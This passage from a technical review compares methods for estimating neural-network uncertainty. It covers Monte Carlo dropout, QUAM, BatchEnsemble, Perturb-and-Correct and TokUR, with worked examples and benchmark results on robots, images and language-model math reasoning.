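In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the main reply, Gal, Hron and Kendall largely accept the objection. They agree that the dropout rate must fall towards zero as data accumulate. If the rate is fixed, a network can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and it then fits the data badly. In the one-weight model with dropout rate r, the fitted weight is always 2 and the variance is 4r(1 − r). Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36, and a rate of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.04.

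An engineer can tune the dropout rate with a grid search, training the network at several rates and comparing the results on held-out data. This takes a lot of computation for large networks, and is impractical for a robot that constantly collects new data. Gal and colleagues instead let training adjust the rate along with the weights. Their objective includes a bonus for randomness in switching units on and off, which is largest at a rate of 0.5. They divide the bonus by the number of training examples, so it pushes the rate towards 0.5 when there are few examples, while fitting the data pushes the rate towards zero when there are many. Training can't make small adjustments through a strict on/off choice, so they replaced it with values between 0 and 1 that mostly lie near 0 or 1.

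They tested this on noisy points along a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the spread fell and the learned rates dropped from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. On handwritten digits, the rates reached zero in the first two layers but changed relatively little in the later ones. With this method, the spread shrinks as data grows, as it should, but that doesn't establish that the spread is the right size. Osband and colleagues similarly noted in 2018 that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it is to exact Bayesian inference.

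Many users still choose one dropout rate and keep it. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search that settled on 12.5% because this rate gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy is a questionable guide here because it depends only on which class ranks first, not on how much the passes differ. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026), on engineering simulations, uses Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which it describes as typically decreasing with more data. That decrease needs checking when the dropout rate is fixed.

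In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), more training data reduced the spread for networks trained on handwritten digits, with both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the spread rose and fell irregularly with either method. New examples can change the fitted weights in ways that copies of old ones can't, so these results are compatible with Osband's argument, which shows only that the spread doesn't have to shrink. On the digits, larger networks also had a smaller spread, as in the table above.

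### Gaps in the training data

A useful uncertainty score must also be higher where data are missing. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this by fitting a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with no points in the middle of the range. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with two Bayesian methods: a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves, and a small neural network with a sampled posterior. Both Bayesian methods gave wider uncertainty in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout spread stayed almost constant throughout.

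A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The researchers trained a dropout network on 10,000 points around an empty circle. Its errors inside the circle were large, but the spread of its predictions was no larger there than elsewhere.

The spread of Gal and Ghahramani's predictions did grow away from the carbon dioxide data. The difference may come from how far they extended the predictions and from the type of unit. In the one-weight model, the spread grows with the size of the input, wherever the training data lie. An input of 3, for example, gives predictions of 0 and 6. Gal and Ghahramani observed that the spread kept growing with units whose output has no upper limit, but levelled off with units whose output has one. A spread that widens at large inputs is therefore weak evidence that it would also widen in a gap between training inputs.

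Djupskås and colleagues used small networks, simple curves and a single dropout rate of 15%, and they say that rejecting Monte Carlo dropout outright would take more experiments. When they combined dropout networks trained from different random starting weights, the spreads looked much more like the Bayesian ones. That improvement comes from training several networks, which Monte Carlo dropout was supposed to make unnecessary.

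### Models that random sampling misses

Even a correctly sized spread can miss models that fit the data equally well but make different predictions. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A model that recognises grass and a model that recognises the animal's shape fit the data equally well, but they disagree about an empty meadow. If training always learns to recognise grass first, every thinned network will probably call the meadow a cow, and so may every member of a deep ensemble. The low spread would then result from how the tester found the models rather than from the data.

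*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the problem to approximations that explore only one region of well-fitting weights, and so underestimate epistemic uncertainty if quite different solutions lie elsewhere. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) argues that deep ensembles have the same problem, because every training run favors the input features that reduce the error fastest. In the paper's small three-class example, neither a deep ensemble nor Monte Carlo dropout found a model that put a certain test point in the third class, although such models could fit the training data well.

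Their method, QUAM, looks for such models directly. It starts from a model w that someone already intends to use, and defines the epistemic uncertainty of its prediction for an input x as

E[ KL( p(y | x, w) ‖ p(y | x, w̃) ) ].

Here w̃ is another model, the average runs over the posterior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. This measure compares each model with the chosen one, so it differs slightly from the mutual information used for ensembles, which compares each model with the average prediction.

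Random draws estimate this badly when disagreement is rare but large. Suppose the chosen model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, as do 98% of the models that fit the data, while the other 2% give it 0.1. The divergence between the two predictions is about 2.5 bits, so the true average is about 0.05 bits. Ten random draws include none of the 2% about 82% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise it is at least 0.25 bits, about five times too high.

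QUAM therefore searches for a change δ to the weights that solves

maximise D( p(y | x, w), p(y | x, w + δ) )
subject to log p(w | data) − log p(w + δ | data) ≤ γ.

D measures the difference between the two predictions. The constraint says that the changed model may be only slightly less probable than the original, given the training data, and γ sets how much less. In practice, the program minimises

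−D + c × (new training loss − original training loss − γ),

where the loss measures how badly a model fits the data. It raises the penalty c from round to round, so that a poor fit becomes more and more costly.

Schweighofer and colleagues found that repeated searches tended to end in similar models, so they run one search per class, each pushing the prediction towards that class. For a digit classifier, for example, one search looks for a well-fitting model that classifies the image as a 0, and another for one that classifies it as a 1. The final estimate averages the disagreement of all the models found during the searches, giving more weight to those with lower training loss.

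### What QUAM achieved, and at what cost

The table gives AUROC values for five tests, using each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the score. The baseline is the entropy of the chosen model's prediction, which requires no other models. The networks in the first two tests were trained on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. ImageNet-A contains pictures that belong to ImageNet categories but that standard classifiers get wrong with high confidence.

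| Task | Baseline | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | QUAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits or clothing | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Digits or letters | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.937 |
| ImageNet or ImageNet-O | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.753 |
| ImageNet or ImageNet-A | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.872 |
| Correct or wrong answers on ImageNet | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.904 |

QUAM came first or nearly tied for first in every test. Its lead was small on the digits and larger on ImageNet-O, a set of misleading pictures on which ordinary ensembles were overconfident. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the baseline, one network's entropy, on both digit tests. On ImageNet, the disagreement measured by dropout and by the ensemble was clearly worse than the baseline at spotting wrong answers.

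The ImageNet comparison was not entirely even. All the methods used variants of one image network, EfficientNet, and QUAM changed only the network's last layer. Dropout also acted only on that layer, because the architecture has it only there. The ensemble in the table combined ready-made EfficientNets of different sizes, instead of the usual networks from repeated training runs. An ensemble that retrained only the last layer did worst, with 0.562 on ImageNet-O. This suggests that searching for disagreement helped more than having several last layers.

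Schweighofer and colleagues also tested QUAM on a two-dimensional toy problem, where they treated the result of a very thorough sampling method as the ground truth. QUAM came closest to that result, especially far from the boundary between the two classes, where the other methods underestimated the uncertainty.

QUAM must repeat its searches for every input. With one search per class, a digit needs ten searches and an ImageNet picture needs a thousand. Each search takes several rounds of optimisation, which also check the fit to the training data. Searching only the most probable classes saves time. When the number of classes was limited so that both methods used the same amount of computation, QUAM still beat Monte Carlo dropout on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A.

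Running QUAM on every input in both sets, with all thousand classes, took less computation than training one more ensemble member. But QUAM has to repeat its computation for each new input, whereas an ensemble is trained only once. QUAM therefore seems better suited to a few important decisions, such as individual medical diagnoses, than to processing thirty camera images a second.

The result also depends on what counts as fitting the data equally well. A large network can often memorise one odd example with little effect on its other answers. If γ allows a loose fit and the search may change every weight, it could find a disagreeing model for almost any input, even an ordinary one. Restricting the search to the last layer and weighting models by their fit both reduce this risk, but the tester still has to choose the tolerance.

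### BatchEnsemble and the collapse of its members

QUAM makes disagreement an explicit goal. BatchEnsemble only gives its members a way to differ, the rank-1 adjustment by which each member i multiplies the shared weight table W:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ).

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, r_i is a list with one number for each row, and s_i is a list with one number for each column. For a layer with 64 inputs and 32 outputs, four separate networks need 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 2,048 shared weights and 4 × 96 = 384 entries in the r_i and s_i lists.

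Zamyatin and colleagues found very little disagreement among BatchEnsemble members on CIFAR-10 and looked for the reason in a simpler setting. They trained a small network with four members on MNIST and compared the members' answers on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. The members almost never disagreed on any of the three sets. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity of the members' weights, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional to each other. It was low for separately trained networks but close to 1 for the BatchEnsemble members, which were in effect one model.

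Zamyatin and colleagues explain this by the narrow range of weights that BatchEnsemble can reach. They prove that its possible members make up a vanishingly small part of what separate training allows, but that small part could still contain models that behave very differently. In a fully connected layer, switching off input units is a special case of the BatchEnsemble pattern, with every row number equal to 1 and every column number equal to 0 or 1. Yet in their CIFAR-10 experiments, Monte Carlo dropout produced about twelve times as much disagreement as BatchEnsemble on the unfamiliar house numbers. Those image networks consist mostly of other kinds of layer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

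Training may be a larger part of the explanation. The adjustments start at random values around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the members differ at first. Training then fits them all to the same examples through the same shared weights, and the objective doesn't reward differences between them. Dropout patterns remain random because training doesn't fit them to the data.

Monte Carlo dropout's greater disagreement didn't bring better detection, however. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 0.884, slightly below those of BatchEnsemble and the single network, with overlapping error ranges. These scores use the confidence of the averaged prediction, so they don't test disagreement directly. The Bayesian argument also depends on training with dropout, but the researchers had trained these networks without it and switched it on only for testing. A more flexible form of BatchEnsemble, with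 separate adjustments inside each image filter, raised the AUROC by 0.023 and roughly quadrupled the disagreement, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 93.8% to 93.1%.

BatchEnsemble mostly saved storage. It had 11.2 million weights, compared with 44.7 million for four separate networks, but training still took 61 minutes rather than 75, because every member had to be trained on every example. A single network took 15 minutes.

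Ensemble members built from small structural changes can therefore fit the data well and still hardly differ from one another. Quint's method perturbs one layer at random and refits the next, in an attempt to make the members really differ while still fitting the data.

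## Perturb-and-Correct: perturbing one layer and repairing the next

A perturbed model is more informative if it still behaves normally on familiar data. To achieve this, a tester can choose weight changes that hardly affect the training predictions, or change the weights at random and then repair the damage. Quint's method, Perturb-and-Correct, repairs the damage. Several earlier methods look for harmless changes instead, but they rely on the same gaps in the data.

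### Weight changes that the training data cannot detect

Suppose a layer receives signals h1 and h2 from two hidden units and outputs w1·h1 + w2·h2. Training sets the weights to (1, 0), so the output is h1. In the training data, h1 and h2 are always equal. If a tester adds 0.3 to the first weight and subtracts 0.3 from the second, the changes cancel and every training prediction stays the same. But at the unfamiliar point h1 = 1, h2 = −1, the output rises from 1 to 1.6.

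Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, turned this observation into a score. They find the m directions in which changing the weights raises the training loss most steeply, and treat all the others as flat. The score for an input x is

E(x) = ‖ (I − UUᵀ) g(x) ‖.

Here g(x) lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight, and the columns of U are the m steep directions. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes the part of g(x) that lies along those directions, so the score measures how much the prediction depends on weight changes that the training data hardly constrain. In the two-unit layer, g(x) is (h1, h2), and the only steep direction is the one that raises both weights equally. The score is 0 at (1, 1) and about 1.41 at (1, −1).

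Madras and colleagues compared the score with the actual disagreement among twenty networks trained from different seeds, and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.87 on four small datasets. The score also depends on m. If m is too small, the score counts some directions as flat even though the data constrain them, and so overstates the uncertainty. If m is too large, it leaves out some directions that the data don't constrain.

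The flat directions can also be used to build an ensemble. *Bayes without Underfitting* (2024) describes a method that draws random weight noise and removes whatever part of it would change the predictions on one batch of training examples. The method then does the same for the next batch and keeps cycling through the batches. Each cycle takes about as much computation as one pass of training. A thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), develops the same idea into an approximate posterior. Training predictions are guaranteed to stay the same for a linearised network, whose predictions change in exact proportion to changes in the weights. In a real network, a large step in a flat direction can still change them.

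SCOD, short for Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection, gives a score without sampling any models. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the Fisher information matrix F(x). For a small weight change dw, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately dwᵀ F(x) dw. If F_D is the average of this matrix over M training examples, the score is

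Unc(x) = trace( F(x) Σ ), with Σ = ½ ( M F_D + I/(2ε²) )⁻¹.

Σ describes how far each combination of weights could plausibly move. It is small in directions that affect the training predictions and large elsewhere, and ε limits the movement where the data don't constrain the weights. The trace gives the average change in the prediction under weight noise with this distribution, without having to sample the noise.

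F_D has one row and one column for every weight, so it is too large to store. Sharma and colleagues instead pass over the training data once, build a compressed version of the matrix called a sketch, and keep only its strongest directions. Ignoring the weaker ones can only raise the score, so the approximation is conservative. In their tests, SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than the entropy of the network's own prediction until they restricted SCOD to the last layers.

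### Adding the noise and refitting the next layer

Perturb-and-Correct doesn't look for harmless directions. It has four steps:

1. Choose a hidden layer and a calibration set, which is a sample of the training inputs. Record the signals that the next layer produces for each of them.
2. Add random noise to the hidden layer's weights.
3. Run the calibration inputs through the noisy layer, and refit the next layer so that it produces the recorded signals as closely as possible.
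4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise for each ensemble member, then compare or average the members' predictions.

The noise is low-rank. Quint draws K random directions (usually 20) in the hidden layer's weight table, and all ensemble members share them. Each member adds a different random combination of these directions, scaled by the perturbation strength σ. Most of her ensembles have 50 members.

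The refit is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that discourages large changes. Let h(x) be the hidden layer's output for input x before the noise and h̃(x) its output afterwards. The next layer's original weights and biases are W₀ and b₀. The program looks for the new W and b that minimise

Σ ‖ W h̃(x) + b − (W₀ h(x) + b₀) ‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖² + λ ‖b − b₀‖²,

where the sum runs over the calibration inputs. The first term measures how far the repaired layer's signals are from the original ones. The other two keep the new weights and biases close to the old ones, and λ sets how strongly. All the targets are the network's own signals, so the repair doesn't need labels. It also doesn't correct the original network's mistakes.

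A tester can fit each member's repair to a different random sample of the calibration inputs, which adds more variety. The tester can also perturb several layers, repairing each one before adding noise to the next.

### An example with two hidden units

The two-unit layer illustrates the repair. The original output is h1, and h2 = h1 in all the calibration data. One member replaces h1 with h1 + 0.5·h2, and another replaces it with h1 − 0.5·h2. The example has no biases and, unlike a real network, no nonlinear function between the noise and the repair.

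On the calibration data, the first member's signals are always in the ratio 1.5 to 1. To restore the original output, the new weights a and b must satisfy 1.5a + b = 1. Many pairs satisfy this, and a very small ridge penalty selects the one closest to the original (1, 0), which is about (0.77, −0.15). For the other member, the condition is 0.5a + b = 1, and the closest pair is (1.2, 0.4).

| Model | Repaired weights | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) |
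|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| h1 becomes h1 + 0.5·h2 | (0.77, −0.15) | 1 | 0.54 |
| h1 becomes h1 − 0.5·h2 | (1.2, 0.4) | 1 | 1.40 |

Without the repair, the two members would output 1.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), and 0.5 and 1.5 at (1, −1). They would disagree by the same amount at both points, so their disagreement would not indicate which point was unfamiliar. The repair removes the disagreement at the familiar point and leaves most of it at the unfamiliar one.

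The result depends on a gap in the calibration data. If the data also included (1, −1), the first member's best weights would be (1, −0.5), which cancel the noise for every input, so the members would never disagree. In a real network, complete cancellation is unlikely because the nonlinear function changes the noisy signals in ways that a linear refit can't generally reverse.

### What the repair leaves behind

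The difference between the repaired layer's output and the original output is called the residual, r(x). Let a(x) be the list of signals that enter the refitted layer, with a 1 added for the bias, and let Θ be the layer's original table of biases and weights. The noise changes a(x) by Δa(x). Quint shows that

r(x) = Θ [ Δa(x) − Σᵢ αᵢ(x) Δa(xᵢ) ],

where the xᵢ are the calibration inputs. The weights αᵢ(x) come from the regression:

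α(x) = X̃ ( X̃ᵀX̃ + λI )⁻¹ ã(x).

Here ã(x) is the list of signals after the noise is added, and each row of the table X̃ is this list for one calibration input. The sum in the residual predicts the noise's effect on x from its effects on the calibration inputs. The repair removes the predicted effect and leaves the prediction error.

In the two-unit example with (1, 1) as the only calibration input, the first member's noise raises h1 by 0.5 at that input but lowers it by 0.5 at (1, −1). The regression gives the calibration input a weight of −0.077 for this new point, so it predicts a change of about −0.04. The correction cancels only that part, and the remaining −0.46 lowers the output from 1 to 0.54, as in the table.

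The formula is an exact identity. In numerical checks on three robot simulations, the two sides typically agreed to about 13 digits. It also limits how large the residual can be:

‖r(x)‖ ≤ ‖Θ‖ ( ‖Δa(x)‖ + √h(x) · D ), with h(x) = ã(x)ᵀ ( X̃ᵀX̃ + λI )⁻¹ ã(x).

‖Θ‖ is the most the layer can stretch a list of signals, and D is the overall size of the noise's effect on the calibration set. h(x) is the leverage, a standard measure in regression of how poorly the fitted data cover a new point. It is small when the calibration set varies a lot in the direction of x.

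The bound limits the residual for familiar inputs but doesn't guarantee a large residual for unfamiliar ones. With λ = 0.01, the first member's leverage in the example is about 1 at (1, 1), 123 at (1, −1) and 100 at (10, 10). By this measure, (10, 10) is almost as unfamiliar as (1, −1), but the two members still give similar outputs there, 10.02 and 9.96, because it lies on the line h2 = h1, where the repair works.

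Quint gives a further argument for why disagreement should grow with distance from the calibration data. She treats the residual as proportional to the noise, which is accurate only when the noise is small. She reports that the noise in her robot experiments was roughly 30 to 300 times too large for this. The mechanism is plausible, but only experiments can show that useful disagreement appears at practical noise levels.

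### Simulated robots

Quint trained networks to predict how a simulated robot's state changes after an action, in 11 environments built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The training data came from expert controllers. For the largest shift, called "far", she had the robots take random actions. She chose each method's settings using only held-out expert data, so no method could be tuned to the shifted data.

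Perturb-and-Correct had the best far-shift AUROC in 9 of the 11 environments, averaged over ten seeds. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 0.993, while the next-best method, a deep ensemble, scored 0.579. On HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid has to get up from the floor, it scored 0.977 and the next-best method scored 0.726. In every environment except these two and Humanoid, at least one other method scored above 0.9, which left little room for improvement. The deep ensembles also had fewer members than Perturb-and-Correct, 5 compared with 50.

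The repair didn't always preserve behaviour on familiar data. Of the six methods, Perturb-and-Correct had the lowest prediction error on expert data in five environments but the highest in three. Some of the low errors are puzzling. On Ant, its error was about half that of the deep ensemble, even though the members of Perturb-and-Correct imitate the signals of one trained network. Averaging the members may explain part of this, but such a large gap raises some doubt about how closely the networks were matched.

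The result for Humanoid, a walking robot, is the least secure. Perturb-and-Correct scored 0.837 in the main comparison, against less than 0.3 for every rival. In a separate study with 27 seeds, it scored 0.570 for the mildest shift, 0.522 for a larger one and 0.343 for random actions. The ensemble in that study tended to be less uncertain about random actions than about expert ones. Quint warns against comparing the two studies' scores directly because their procedures differed, but the win on Humanoid evidently depends on the procedure.

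A score below 0.5 could also mean that the humanoid's movements are easier to predict under random actions than during expert walking. Lower uncertainty on the random-action data would then be appropriate, but it would still reduce the AUROC. The deep ensemble scored only 0.285 on Humanoid, yet within the random-action data its uncertainty tracked its errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

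SCOD did much worse on the same networks, with a far-shift AUROC that averaged 0.512 over three seeds, compared with 0.920 for Perturb-and-Correct. It scored 0.995 on Pusher, but 0.110 on Ant and 0.028 on Hopper, where it nearly always ranked expert data as the less familiar. This may be because the networks also output an estimate of their own error. When that estimate is large, a given change in the predicted state alters the probabilities less, and SCOD's score falls. If the networks estimated large errors after random actions, SCOD could have given those cases low scores, as if they were familiar.

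Quint also compared random noise directions with directions selected using familiar data. Random directions gave a higher far-shift AUROC in all five seeds of each of three environments. On Ant, the average was 0.88 with random directions and 0.47 with selected ones. The selected directions changed the hidden signals less once the data shifted, and the members' outputs tended to change in similar ways. Searching for weight changes that look harmless may therefore remove some of the disagreement between members that a tester wants to see.

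### Photographs, and a simpler score

For photographs, Quint used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and an 86.6-million-weight vision transformer trained on ImageNet. She tested each on near-OOD images, which resemble the training photographs, and far-OOD images, which are less similar. The table gives AUROC out of 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
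| Perturb-and-Correct | 91.55 | 95.09 | 76.49 | 87.89 |
| Same noise, no repair | – | – | 72.53 | 84.40 |
| Original network's confidence | – | – | 73.52 | 86.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.10 | 94.63 | – | – |
| SCOD | 89.69 | 92.56 | 75.15 | 88.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.98 | 93.25 | 78.82 | 92.55 |

On CIFAR-10, Perturb-and-Correct was slightly better than the deep ensemble at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Its lead on far-OOD images is smaller than the standard deviation of its own score across seeds, which was 0.50. Its lead on near-OOD images is more reliable and matters more at a strict threshold. When the threshold is set to catch 95% of near-OOD images, Perturb-and-Correct wrongly flags 33% of ordinary images, compared with 40% for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble classified ordinary images more accurately, at 96.6% against 95.6%.

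The ImageNet experiment isolates the effect of the repair. Quint chose the strongest noise that lowered the ensemble's accuracy on familiar images by no more than half a percentage point. This noise was twice as large as the weights it was added to. The original network got 81.07% of the test images right, the repaired ensemble 80.83%, and an ensemble with the same noise but no repair 80.62%. At this strength the repair made only a small difference to accuracy, but it raised AUROC by 3.96 points on near-OOD images and 3.49 on far-OOD images. Without the repair, the ensemble was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network was using its confidence alone. When she doubled the noise, the repaired ensemble lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the unrepaired one lost nearly 11.

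She acknowledges that she looked at OOD results for several noise strengths before settling on the limit of half a percentage point, so the test was not fully blind. The choice probably didn't inflate the results much, because a looser limit of one percentage point would have given higher AUROC on both sets.

These scores are the entropy of the averaged prediction, so they don't measure how well disagreement does on its own.

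Mahalanobis distance needs no ensemble. It measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, in units that depend on how much the training data vary in each direction. For activations h, with average μ and covariance matrix C in the training data, the squared distance is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ).

Suppose the activations usually vary by about 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A change of 1 then counts as a distance of 0.1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. For a classifier, the tester measures the distance to each class's average and uses the smallest.

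On ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance beat Perturb-and-Correct by more than 2 points on near-OOD images and more than 4 on far-OOD images. Quint traced the difference to the directions in which the two methods are sensitive. The final activations have 768 directions. Mahalanobis distance scored 81.81 on near-OOD images when it used only the 96 directions in which ordinary images vary least, and 68.32 when it used the 96 in which they vary most. Her perturbations moved the activations most along the directions in which ordinary images vary most, with 26.7% of the movement in the 96 most variable directions and only 4.7% in the 96 least variable. An image can therefore be unusual in a direction in which the ensemble members barely differ, and their predictions for it will agree.

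Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input is but doesn't change the prediction. Averaging the repaired members changes the predicted probabilities, and on ImageNet it made them better calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 9 percentage points to about 5, though the ensemble's predictions had also been temperature-scaled. For someone who only needs to detect unfamiliar images, Mahalanobis distance looked like the better choice on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

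A simpler score also did better in a test on text. Quint applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model trained to sort bank customers' questions into categories. On the hardest unfamiliar questions, Perturb-and-Correct had an AUROC of 0.907, behind Monte Carlo dropout at 0.917 and an "energy" score computed from the original network's raw outputs at 0.929. Repairing the next layer had raised AUROC from 0.885 on these questions but slightly lowered it on two easier sets. The repair was still essential for sensible probabilities, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 53 percentage points to 3.

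### Construction and running costs

Building the ensemble takes little time once a network has been trained. For CIFAR-10, one training run took 8,010 seconds, and according to Quint, building all 50 members takes no more than about 100 seconds. Training 50 separate networks would take around 400,500 seconds. On ImageNet, building 20 members took 285 seconds, nearly all of it spent on a single pass over the images to record activations.

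Perturb-and-Correct saves training time, but its ensembles are no faster to run. On CIFAR-10, 50 repaired members took 7.53 milliseconds per image, compared with 7.26 for 50 separate networks. Many people use ensembles of just five networks, which need a tenth of the computation per prediction. A system that makes millions of predictions could eventually lose more time running the extra members than it saved in training.

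Perturbing a late layer avoids most of this extra computation, because the ensemble members share the results of all earlier layers. On ImageNet, where the noise was in the last block, the original network processed 100.4 images a second and the 20-member ensemble processed 98.4.

### Choices that can change the result

The noise strength σ has a narrow useful range. On CIFAR-10, performance improved up to a σ of 25. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to about 35% at 50 and about 10% at 100, which is no better than guessing. Held-out data from the training source are enough to detect such a collapse, but not to choose among the strengths that preserve accuracy, because which one gives the most useful disagreement depends on the distribution shift.

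The choice of layer mattered less in the same experiment. Quint compared an early, a middle and a late block of the network, and near-OOD AUROC ranged from 89.3 to 91.6. She chose the late block because it predicted held-out familiar data best, and it also had the highest AUROC. In a transformer, an early layer is harder to repair because later attention layers mix information between parts of the image. The repair would have to reproduce the signals for all the parts that matter, not just the summary used for classification.

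The calibration set needs enough variety to keep the repair stable. In the robot networks, each refitted unit has 201 coefficients. With about 201 calibration examples, the repair can match all of them exactly and still make large errors on other familiar inputs. A small ridge penalty reduced this peak in error by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In four of the 11 environments, the selected settings gave each member about 205 examples, close to where the error peaks. Adding data doesn't automatically make the repair safer. On CIFAR-10, the repair failed with 2,048 calibration images but worked with somewhat smaller and larger sets, which Quint attributes to numerical instability.

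The calibration set also determines which inputs count as familiar. If it leaves out an ordinary kind of input, such as photographs taken at night, the members may disagree about those photographs. If it includes a kind of input that the original network handles badly, the repair makes every member reproduce the same bad signals, which reduces the disagreement that might have given a warning.

Even with a good calibration set, the repaired members may still agree on some shifted inputs, because the repair works on activations. If the original network recognises cows by the grass around them, an empty meadow will produce much the same activations as the calibration photographs of cows, and all 50 repaired members may classify it as a cow with high confidence.

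## TokUR: weight noise in language-model reasoning

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and one wrong token in a calculation can spoil everything after it. *TokUR* (token-level uncertainty estimation for reasoning; Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses weight noise to estimate how uncertain a model is at each token of a mathematical solution. Unlike Perturb-and-Correct, TokUR has no repair step, so the noise must be weak enough that the model still works.

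### Adding the noise

An attention layer combines information from different tokens in the text. Two of its weight tables, called the query and key tables, determine how much each earlier token counts. TokUR perturbs both tables in every attention layer. For a table W₀, it starts with a singular value decomposition:

W₀ = U diag(d) Vᵀ.

This rewrites the table as a set of separate channels. Each column of V is an input pattern, the matching column of U is the output pattern it produces, and the matching number in d is the strength of the connection. The program takes the r′ columns of U with the greatest strengths, calls them U′, and forms the noisy table

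W = W₀ + U′εᵀ.

Every entry of ε is an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By default, r′ is 8 and σ is 0.1.

Suppose a table has two inputs and two outputs, and the noise uses only one column of U, (0.6, 0.8). If the random numbers are 0.1 and −0.05, then for an input of (1, 1) the noise adds 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 times that column, or (0.03, 0.04), to the output. For another input, it can add a different multiple of the same column. A full-sized table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has about 4.2 million weights, but its rank-8 noise uses only 16,384 random numbers.

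### Scoring an answer

The unperturbed model generates the answer. At each position, the noisy copies (two by default) compute their own probabilities for the next token from the question and the answer so far, but don't influence which token comes next. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to study the uncertainty estimates separately from any effect of the noise on accuracy.

TokUR then splits the uncertainty at each token with the same entropy formula as for an ensemble. The score for the whole answer is the sum over its T tokens:

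U(answer) = U(token 1) + U(token 2) + … + U(token T),

where U can be the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose the next token can only be "6" or "8", and the two noisy copies give "6" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The copies' entropies are 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average about 0.68. The difference, about 0.05 bits, is the epistemic part. If the probabilities are twice as far apart, at 1.0 and 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but the epistemic part is about five times as large, at about 0.24 bits.

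The tester controls this spread through σ. When the noise is weak, the spread of the probabilities is proportional to σ, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty is proportional to σ². Noise ten times weaker therefore gives an epistemic estimate about a hundred times smaller for the same trained model. The size of the estimate means nothing by itself, but the ranking of tokens or answers at a fixed σ can still be informative. With stronger noise, these relationships no longer hold, and the ranking can change too.

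When the spread is small, two copies give on average half the epistemic uncertainty that many copies would. This halving doesn't affect the ranking, but using only two copies also adds random error, so individual estimates can be far from the average. Zhang and colleagues list this high variance as an unsolved problem.

They also tested different noise strengths (σ) on the smallest of their models. Average uncertainty rose steadily with σ, then sharply above about 0.2, where they judged the noisy weights to be too far from the trained ones. They chose a σ of 0.1 after finding that the epistemic score was no real improvement on the model's own log-probabilities when the noise was very weak, and that very strong noise made all three scores worse at detecting wrong answers.

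### Spotting wrong answers

The main experiments used 1,300 problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), 500 from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and 5,000 from DeepScaleR, a harder collection. The models were Llamas with 1 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion. The table gives each method's AUROC, out of 100, for telling the smaller Llama's wrong answers from its right ones. Log-likelihood is the log of the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Self-Certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, and DeepConf uses the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.

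| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, average per token | 69.0 | 55.4 | 53.8 |
| Entropy, average per token | 71.2 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Self-Certainty, average per token | 73.4 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| DeepConf, average per token | 75.7 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| TokUR total, average per token | 70.9 | 57.1 | 56.2 |
| TokUR epistemic, average per token | 66.0 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| TokUR total, sum | 75.1 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
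| TokUR epistemic, sum | 71.8 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Log-likelihood, sum | 73.7 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Length of the answer | 65.7 | 76.3 | 78.7 |

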